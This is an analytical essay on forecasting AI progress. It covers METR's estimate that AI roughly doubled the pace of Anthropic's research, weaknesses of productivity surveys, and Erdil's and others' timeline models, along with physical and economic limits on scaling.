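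METR was confident that the growth of training compute had not sped up enough to explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more.

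METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments, and found no evidence of a major one. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of individual bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### How much outsiders can check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies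 go faster.

That is a reasonable motive, but the public gets a conclusion and only some of the reasons for it. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. A reader who trusts METR's competence and honesty still can't tell whether a different expert would have reached the same figure.

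The study found a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

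The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the company has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models may plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold, but that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

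Cotra's reading depends on the baseline. METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, falls within the years that METR warned may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company had sustained a faster rate earlier, the policy's ratio would be below two.

### What staff reports of 12-fold productivity are worth

Some of the largest productivity estimates in METR's study came from informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff. Users of the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

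METR had good reason to distrust such answers, because its own randomized trial had shown that people can be wrong even about whether AI has helped them. In early 2025, it asked 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

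The tools have since improved, and METR ran a follow-up in late 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up materially. The AI Futures Project puts the measured uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but some developers refused to take part in the trial because they might have to work without AI, and others left out the tasks on which AI would help most. One participant told METR (2026) that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20.

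Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and doesn't help with the rest, so the total falls from 200 hours to 110, an uplift of 1.8. If the developer keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of a trial, the trial will show no uplift. People become more reluctant to enter a fair experiment as AI improves, so trials like this now tend to give figures that are too low, while surveys probably give figures that are too high.

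The wording of a survey also affects the answer. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants gave a median answer that AI had made them three times as fast, but reported that it had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. One likely reason is that people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher may make a chart ten times faster than she could by hand, but gain little if she would have managed without it. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

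Anthropic's surveys have drawn similar criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. In an April survey, the average reported productivity uplift was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic gained as much from AI as it would from having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood's author thought this very unlikely.

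Counting output avoids relying on people's perceptions but introduces other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if each line was as good and as concise as before, researchers had more than doubled their effective output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, much of the increase reflects longer code rather than more work done.

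Even an accurate 12-fold gain wouldn't make progress 12 times as fast. With the diminishing returns to labour in Kwa's forecasting model, and his starting growth rates for software efficiency (fivefold a year) and compute (2.6-fold), multiplying labour by *m* changes the overall pace by a factor of

$$\frac{m^{\alpha}\ln 5+\ln 2.6}{\ln 5+\ln 2.6}$$

The table uses the typical value of α in his model and the maximum.

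| Labour multiplied by | Overall pace if α = 0.2 | Overall pace if α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| 12 | 1.40 | 1.87 |

By this calculation, the polls and METR's twofold estimate are roughly compatible only if staff really are about 12 times as productive and α is near the top of its range. If the polled figure is too high, then either AI is speeding up research in some way other than adding labour, such as by helping people choose better experiments, or the equation is wrong, or METR's estimate is too high.

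### Other explanations for the acceleration

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Inputs can explain it only if they grew faster than before. If a company triples its compute every year, that tripling contributes to the pace in both periods and can't explain why the second was faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the most obvious candidate, but a company can also hire faster, buy more training data or give its researchers more chips for experiments. METR examined several of these inputs and still named non-AI factors as a reason its estimate might be too high. No one else can judge how large those factors were because of the redactions.

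Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Anthropic pays for the computing that its AI agents use, and METR had records of that spending. An economist could count the spending as another input, while METR would count the research it buys as AI's contribution. A forecaster mainly needs to know whether the same money would have produced as much progress if there had been no capable agents to spend it on.

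New methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of the four measures it tested. Separate trends for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and for other models described the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. AI was doing little AI research when that trend began, so a doubling of the pace doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible. A similar change in training methods could be among the non-AI causes that METR suspected in late 2025.

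Naam objects that Anthropic was catching up. A company that starts behind its rivals can copy what works, so its models can improve faster than the frontier, the best models in the industry. If the frontier rises 14 points a year and a company 10 points behind closes the gap in a year, its score rises 24 points. The company appears to have sped up by a factor of 1.7, even though the frontier has not sped up.

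METR's results give this objection some support. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offered two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make 1.9 too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the wider comparison misleading. Catching up also can't explain further gains once a company has drawn level, so Naam's explanation should weaken if Anthropic's newest models keep to the faster rate.

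How surprising the study is depends largely on whether one uses 1.9 or 1.4. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution is about 1.3. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so the lower figure would hardly change his forecast.

AECI may overstate AI's progress because it consists of tasks that a computer can mark. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. In OpenAI's records of real research tasks, performance at 80% reliability barely improved between March and October, which suggests that this is a serious possibility. METR also saw evidence of the opposite, since AECI had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

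### From a twofold pace to a forecast for 2027

Lifland and colleagues took METR's central figures and inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The simplest calculation, which gives AI 80% of the extra speed, produces 1.8. But separate causes of a speed-up usually multiply. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in that sense, its factor is

$$2^{0.8}\approx 1.74$$

and everything else contributes a factor of 1.15, because 1.74 × 1.15 is 2. Starting from AECI's 1.9 instead of 2 gives about 1.7 by either method, so the method hardly matters. METR's uncertainty matters much more. With the same 80% share, overall speed-ups of 1.3 and 3 imply AI contributions of 1.2 and 2.4, and if AI caused only half of a doubling its factor is 1.4.

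Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold overall pace is much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, which by the table above would raise the overall pace by about a tenth. It is also five months ahead of the schedule in the *AI 2027* scenario.

They then forecast the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone at which human researchers become obsolete:

| Method | Date |
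|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of AI improving itself | During 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
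| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The first row comes from *conditioning*, which means the forecasters discarded every run of their existing model that didn't match the new estimate and took the median date of the rest. The surviving runs are unusual, because even under Kokotajlo's August settings the chance of a match was less than 4%. In the median surviving run, AI had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026.

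That seems doubtful. McCandlish summarized METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and METR's researchers later judged that none of the evaluations AI models designed in its November tests was useful. If AI achieved the speed-up in some other way, the surviving runs reached the right number for the wrong reason, and their later dates have little value. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecasts moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly than in most of the runs that matched November alone.

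Conditioning on 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as though it were known. If someone believed there was only a 4% chance of so large a speed-up, METR's report would have to be 24 times as likely with that speed-up as without it to raise the chance to 50%. A report with an interval this wide may not be such strong evidence. The forecasters can answer that their model was never their whole view, and that a result this far from its predictions is a reason to distrust it. But that would also make the model a poor tool for calculating the new date.

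The simpler methods therefore provide better support for the 2027 forecast. Extending the recent growth in research taste gives a date in 2027 without any further acceleration, mainly because the recent pace is much faster than the earlier one. However, the methods share a good deal of evidence. Several use Anthropic's own data, and the labour extrapolation uses the kind of self-reports that METR's trials discredited. Their agreement on a date within about 18 months would be stronger evidence if they had separate sources.

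All the forecasters concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. The forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for one in September.

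### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The acceleration compounds only if each gain in AI's ability speeds up research enough to bring the next gain sooner. METR measured a rate that had roughly doubled, but this doesn't show whether it will double again, and in the research equation the effect of a one-time boost fades.

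*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, calls acceleration *self-sustaining* when AI can keep progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This is a stronger condition than a feedback loop, which AI research has had for a long time. It also differs from full automation, which some people wrongly treat as sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration.

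METR's findings don't meet this condition. METR concluded only that compute growth hadn't accelerated, not that it had stopped, and people still direct the research. A company would come close to a direct test if it kept its chips and staff fixed for a year and checked whether its models' improvement kept accelerating, but no company has a commercial reason to do this.

The speed of AI progress is an unreliable sign of whether that progress is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how AI's contribution to research competes with the growing difficulty of further discoveries. In the model, progress can be very fast without being self-amplifying, because the underlying research is productive. Feedback can also become strong enough to sustain acceleration before the pace visibly changes, and rising difficulty can later end that acceleration. Improvements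 that spread between companies can make the whole industry's progress self-amplifying even when no single company's is. The paper proposes measuring the parts of the feedback loop separately, including how well each improvement carries over into the next model and how long a development cycle takes.

The 2027 forecasts differ in how much they depend on the answer to this question. In Davidson's toy model, AI reaches superintelligence in about a year only if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. The extrapolation of research taste requires the current pace to continue for about another year, but it doesn't require feedback to increase that pace.

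## Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

METR could measure how much faster Anthropic's models were improving because those models already solved many of the test tasks. When every AI fails a task, the scores are all zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Erdil's March 2025 essay is mainly about such tasks. He would forecast them by working out what each one requires and estimating when somebody could supply it.

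Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do, so a forecaster who only extends trends would greatly underestimate that value. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had moved towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, then extrapolated from their answers. An answer of 10% would imply another 180 years. Hanson's method put human-level AI a century or more away, but it assumes that progress is steady on a scale nobody has defined.

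### The human brain as an existence proof

In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast based on the brain's computing power. He estimated that the brain performs around 10^16 operations per second, used Moore's law to find when computers would be powerful enough, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. A fast enough computer would also need the right software, which this calculation leaves out.

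Erdil includes the software. He lists four things that together should be enough to build a neural network for any cognitive task a person can do:

| Requirement | Amount | Basis for the figure | Available in March 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to run the AI | 10^15 FLOP per second | Estimated speed of the brain | Yes |
| Compute to train it | 10^24 FLOP | That speed over 30 years of life | Yes, since about 2023 |
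| A training algorithm | Much smaller than 100 MB, and discoverable with much less than 10^45 FLOP | Size of the human genome, and physical limits on evolution | No |
| Training data | As much as a person takes in over a lifetime of learning | Human experience | Yes, for most tasks |

The figures for the algorithm come from evolution. People inherit their ability to learn through the genome, so the instructions for it can't be longer than the genome. Evolution produced those instructions by trial and error, and thermodynamics limits how much useful computation it could have used. Erdil takes 10^45 FLOP as the upper limit.

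These conditions are sufficient but may not all be necessary. A company could make up for a worse algorithm with more compute, and Erdil expects the first human-level AI to be built that way. Still, if three of the four conditions hold and AI remains worse than people at many tasks, the missing condition is probably the algorithm. The forecast then depends on how long it takes to find a better one.

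### How Erdil gets 10% by 2030

Nobody knows how much compute the search will take. Erdil assumes that the answer lies somewhere between the total spent so far, which he puts at 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP, and evolution's 10^45. He gives every tenfold step in that range the same probability. The chance of success by a given date is then

$$P=\frac{\log_{10}G}{\log_{10}U-\log_{10}S}$$

where *S* is the compute spent so far, *U* is the upper bound and *G* is the factor by which the total grows. Erdil expected a thousandfold increase by the end of the decade, which is three tenfold steps. Starting from 10^30, there are 15 steps to the upper bound, and 3/15 is 20%. Starting from 10^26, there are 19 steps and the chance is 16%. He then halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

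The upper bound has a large effect on the result:

| Upper bound | Chance by 2030, starting from 10^26 | Chance by 2030, starting from 10^30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^45 FLOP | 16% | 20% |
| 10^40 FLOP | 21% | 30% |
| 10^35 FLOP | 33% | 60% |

There is a good case for lowering Erdil's upper limit. It is the most computation evolution could have done, and evolution tries changes at random, whereas researchers can study why a method failed before trying the next one. The table therefore suggests that 20% is too low, if the rest of the model is right.

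The assumption that the probability is spread evenly over tenfold steps in FLOP matters as much, and has less support. Easy discoveries would probably have been made already, so the probability of each step might instead rise in a straight line from zero at 10^30 FLOP to its highest value at 10^45. The chance by 2030 would then fall to 4%. If the probability fell in a straight line over the same range, the chance would be 36%. Spreading the probability evenly over FLOP, instead of over tenfold steps, makes the chance about one in a trillion, because nearly all the FLOP between 10^30 and 10^45 lie near the top. A logarithmic scale is sensible when a quantity could have almost any size, but choosing it largely determines the estimate.

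Halving the result because the model has an even chance of being wrong is also a judgement, since it assumes that there is no chance of human-level AI by 2030 if the model is wrong. Erdil thinks that accounting for the tradeoff between algorithms and compute should make the probability significantly higher than 10%, though he can't say how much higher. His calculation is a good reason not to treat human-level AI by 2030 as absurd, but it isn't precise enough to decide between 10% and 30%.

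The same reasoning implies an order in which AI will master tasks. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that machines do badly at things people find easy, such as seeing and moving, and well at things people find hard, such as arithmetic. The usual explanation is that evolution had a very long time to improve perception and movement, but little time to improve abstract thought. Erdil therefore expects AI to reach human level in scientific reasoning relatively early, whereas an influential 2023 study of jobs treated scientific skills as a sign that a task would be hard for language models. METR's tests of November 2026 give Erdil's prediction mixed support, since AI was improving fast on technical tasks that a computer can check but did poorly at designing evaluations.

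### Forecasts based on the AI of the day

As evidence against extrapolation, Erdil cites several forecasts that judged future AI by the AI of their time. One is Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which tried to estimate which jobs computers could take over. Erdil quotes its claim that a computer can do a task only if a programmer can specify rules for every contingency. Language models now do many tasks even though no one understands their internal computations.

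The quotation is somewhat unfair to Frey and Osborne. A page later, they explain that machine learning already allowed computers to do more than rule-based work wherever enough data existed. They recall that in 2003 economists had listed driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting as tasks outside the routine work computers could do. Ten years later, engineers had automated many related tasks. Frey and Osborne also foresaw algorithms that would learn to write programs from large databases of code.

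They made a clearer mistake about creative work. They thought computers were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades, because programmers would first have to state human creative values clearly enough to encode them. Image generators and language models instead learned from examples, without anyone writing those values down. The forecast was about whole occupations and its period hasn't ended, but the main reason for it no longer holds.

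This example also counts against Erdil's method. When Frey and Osborne wrote about creativity, they asked what a creative task requires rather than extending a trend, and they got the requirement wrong.

The next popular view was that AI systems were "prediction machines". Between 2012 and 2019, most successful systems learned from labelled examples to predict an answer, such as what a photograph shows. The book *Prediction Machines* argued that AI would make prediction cheap. The label also fits language models, which work by prediction, but it didn't help people foresee that a system trained to predict text would write software. Erdil makes a similar point using the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics.

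### Acemoglu's 0.7%

The most detailed forecast Erdil criticizes is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics. If AI works by making individual tasks cheaper, the gain in the whole economy's productivity is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving. Erdil reconstructs the calculation from four estimates:

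- Language models could affect about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages.
- Automation would be worth its cost for 23% of those tasks, a figure from a study of computer vision.
- AI saves about 30% of the labour cost of each such task.
- Labour makes up about half of the task's total cost, so the total saving is 15%.

Multiplying these gives

$$0.20\times0.23\times0.15\approx0.007$$

or a gain of about 0.7%. Erdil gets 0.8% because he converts the 15% cost saving into a 17.6% productivity gain first. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stresses that the 0.71% in Acemoglu's draft is the total for ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

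Acemoglu argued that even this was too high because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, whereas many later ones depend on context and have no objective measure of success to learn from. Adjusting for this lowered his productivity estimate to below 0.55%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that the published paper forecasts a rise in GDP of 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. It also reports his doubt about what new tasks generative AI will create for people. The GDP figure is probably larger than the productivity figure because higher productivity attracts investment.

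Erdil considers about 0.8% reasonable for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better". He objects that AI will learn to do tasks outside the 20%. If AI could affect 60% of tasks, and 80% of those were profitable to automate, the same cost saving would give a gain of about 7%, ten times as much. Hulten's theorem is less reliable for changes that large, but the comparison shows that the forecast depends mostly on two shares measured for the AI of the early 2020s.

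Acemoglu's estimate hasn't failed yet, because most of the ten years it covers are still to come. His reason for lowering it has also held up fairly well, since AI does better on work a computer can mark than on work that needs judgement. By allowing for that gap, he too is reasoning about difficulty, and his disagreement with Erdil is about how long the difficulty will last.

### Why arguments about difficulty are hard to check

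The brain estimates are themselves uncertain, and Kurzweil's figure for the brain's speed is ten times Erdil's. If a forecast's date depends on when enough computing becomes affordable, and prices halve every 2.5 years as in Cotra's biological-anchors model, a tenfold higher requirement delays that date by more than eight years. Erdil's March calculation largely avoids this problem because companies had already passed his figures for the brain. A bigger problem is that the resources needed to find the algorithm are unknown.

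Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from enough work and money, as with Moore's law, and people predict it fairly well. Insight requires an unexpected idea. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve the Riemann hypothesis, even though they at least know what the problem is. Armstrong and Sotala criticize forecasts that go straight from brain-sized computers to AI because the forecasters rarely show that no new insight is needed. Erdil's answer is, in effect, to convert insight into grind by estimating how many FLOP the search would take. This works if trying enough algorithms eventually produces a good one, but less well if progress depends on somebody thinking of the right kind of algorithm to try.

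People can also use arguments to defend conclusions they already hold. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) writes that he suspects most people decide what they want to believe about AI and then look for evidence. He uses himself as an example. Around 2021, he was fairly certain that a system trained to predict the next token could never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs or form an internal model of the world. He had reasons for this view, but language models became far more capable than he had thought possible.

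Carlini compares claims that language models will hit a limit with the claim that nobody can reach the moon by building taller towers. Physics explains why the tower fails, but no known law sets a similar limit for language models. By 2025, some proposed limits had already proved partly wrong. One was that a model can't surpass the examples it learned from, but models trained on weak players' chess games had played better than any of those players. Carlini still expected some fundamental obstacle but didn't know what it would be. He asks sceptics to name in advance an achievement that would change their minds.

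Most AI forecasters never find out how well they reason. Armstrong and Sotala draw on research into when experts perform well, and prompt feedback is one of the most important conditions. Weather forecasters get it the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years may have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, dating back to 1950, from a database assembled by researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied advanced AI. The predicted arrival dates were often 50 years apart. About a third of the predictions fell 16 to 25 years after the forecaster made them, and 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test came within five years of the forecaster's expected lifespan, which counts against the popular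 explanation that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

Their most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts gave the same dates, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether its author was an expert, so the same person could appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's background:

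| Forecaster | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working towards general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The corrected figures support a different worry, that AI experts may have been optimistic about timelines before they became experts. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose a career building it. The groups are small, however, and the table can't show which group was right.

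Knowing more about the subject doesn't remove the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and study the same data often reach very different conclusions. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett say they have roughly the longest and shortest timelines, respectively, at the organisation.

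### What makes judgement more accurate

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied the problem in politics, where forecasters get more feedback. He collected experts' forecasts over about two decades and reported in 2005 that many did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that current conditions would continue. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. In later forecasting tournaments, he and his colleagues found that the most accurate people tended to start from base rates, break questions into parts, revise their forecasts often and track their results.

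A *base rate* is how often something has happened in similar cases. It is a good starting point for predicting whether a growing industry will slow down, because there have been many such industries, but a poor one for predicting the arrival of human-level AI, because every prediction of a first event fails until the event happens.

Erdil breaks the question into four conditions, so a reader can see that three were already met and that the argument is about the fourth. But breaking a question into parts can also make the estimated probability too low. If a forecaster lists seven steps and gives each an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is only 21%, even if there are several other routes to the same result.

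It isn't always obvious how much to update a forecast on new evidence. Suppose the thousandfold increase in compute happens and human-level AI still hasn't arrived. Erdil's even spread now covers 12 steps instead of 15, so the chance for the next thousandfold increase rises from 20% to 25%. But the failure also makes the model somewhat less believable, which is a reason to lower that chance.

Tournaments commonly use the *Brier score*, whose simplest version is

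$$(p-o)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2030, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and one of 20% scores 0.04. If it has, the scores are 0.81 and 0.64. One result can't show which forecaster reasons better, so scoring needs many questions. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters can partly make up for it by predicting intermediate events, as Armstrong and Sotala suggest, although Tetlock's tournament questions mostly resolved within about a year and skill at those may not carry over to decades.

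Experts can also turn their reasoning into a formula. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that when experts perform badly, a simple model built from their own criteria often predicts better than they do. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) later examined five well-known predictions, including Kurzweil's, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. In a post about that paper, Armstrong lists among its lessons that models are superior to expert judgement and that every type of prediction needs more uncertainty.

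### What reasoning adds to a model

Anyone building a model this way still has to choose its target, its causes and the links between them. Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), published seven weeks after his first essay, states these choices explicitly. Its target is the full automation of remote work, and the main trend it uses is the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA.

The trend has no natural endpoint, so Erdil derives one from wages. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. He multiplies this by four to estimate a world total of about $30 trillion, then reduces it to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs. With exponential growth, NVIDIA's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years. Revenue doubles about once a year on this path, so halving the endpoint would bring the date forward by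 only about a year.

Erdil then accounts for the tendency of fast-growing industries to slow down, which the trend leaves out. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and afterwards its growth slowed tenfold. In his preferred forecast for AI, the growth rate falls by around 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. If the first of seven doublings takes a year, all seven take 26 years instead of seven. His own median estimate for full automation was about 20 years, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten.

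Erdil checks this against the brain. If chips keep improving at recent rates, $10 trillion of yearly spending would buy about 10^26 FLOP per second in 20 years, around ten times his estimate for all the human brains in the world. By Kurzweil's figure for the brain, the same chips would only roughly match them. In March, Erdil had used the brain to argue that people who extrapolate expect too little. In April, he used it to support a date much later than the trend implied. The two essays address different claims and don't contradict each other, but the comparison with the brain evidently doesn't determine a date by itself.

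The structure of the model was the riskiest choice. Erdil argued that research needs more compute and real-world data as well as more thinking, so AI couldn't greatly speed up its own development by improving software alone. He expected no substantial acceleration in algorithmic progress until AI had automated much of the economy. METR found a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, mostly because of AI, which is evidence against his view. That evidence is weaker if the true figure is closer to 1.4, METR's estimate for all developers. Even a twofold acceleration is far below the tenfold one that Erdil gave about a 10% chance.

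## Physical and economic ceilings

Erdil's later dates depended on inputs that companies have to buy, build or collect, especially chips and real-world data. These inputs are finite, so any trend that depends on them must eventually stop. Forecasters can calculate the latest date it could stop.

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was the largest AI data centre in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing hardware can draw about 0.95 gigawatts (GW), a little more than the city of San Diego uses on average. In data from 2019 to 2025, Epoch AI found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year. If the largest site keeps doubling at that rate, it will need about 15 GW in 2030 and about 480 GW in 2035. All the power stations in the United States produced an average of 477 GW in 2023, according to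 Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*

Newer figures give an earlier date. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had reached about 1.04 GW, overtaking Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, one site would need the whole country's electricity in early 2034.

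Revenue runs into a limit even sooner. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. It grew tenfold during 2025 and tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of about 80-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes AI investment of nearly $1 trillion a year as almost 1% of world output, which implies that world output is somewhat more than $100 trillion. Anthropic's revenue would pass that in autumn 2029 if it grew tenfold a year, and in early 2028 if it grew 80-fold. The comparison is loose, because a company's revenue includes money it passes on to suppliers while world output counts each product only once, but it is close enough to show that neither growth rate can last long.

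### Why a ceiling doesn't date the slowdown

These dates are upper limits. No country would give all its electricity to one data centre, so growth has to slow earlier, and the date depends on how much a site could really get:

| Share of US generation available to one site | Power | Date reached with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 GW | Early 2029 |
| 10% | 48 GW | Spring 2032 |
| 100% | 477 GW | Autumn 2035 |

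The past growth of the largest site can't tell a forecaster which row is right. The *logistic* curve, the simplest S-shaped curve, shows why. For a quantity that starts at 1, its formula is

$$y(t)=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,2^{-t/D}}$$

where *K* is the ceiling and *D* is very nearly the initial doubling time. Growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has used up, so at a tenth of the ceiling it still has 90% of its full speed. Two curves with very different ceilings therefore begin almost identically:

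| Initial doubling times elapsed | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 126 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 | 1,024 |

After three doubling times, two curves whose ceilings differ a hundredfold are 7% apart. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, and METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was far wider. Neither measure is precise enough to show a 7% gap. By the time the gap is obvious, the quantity with the lower ceiling has already reached about half of that ceiling.

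### "All exponentials become S-curves"

Sceptics often respond to a rising AI chart by pointing out that every exponential in a physical process eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid. They take this as a reason to doubt that AI will reach the level the chart seems to predict. Scott Alexander replied to them in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026.

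Alexander accepts that growth ends. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect. The airspeed record climbed through several generations of engine, each replaced by a better one after reaching its limits, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. But he disputes that forecasters can tell when growth will slow by looking at the curve. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. Official forecasters repeatedly predicted that yearly solar installations would stop growing. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's chart and predicted a flattening, but the next model released was above their curve.

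For a process that nobody understands, Alexander recommends *Lindy's law*, which expects a trend to last about as long again as it has lasted already. One version gives the chance that a trend of age *T* ends within a further time *t* as

$$P=\frac{t}{T+t}$$

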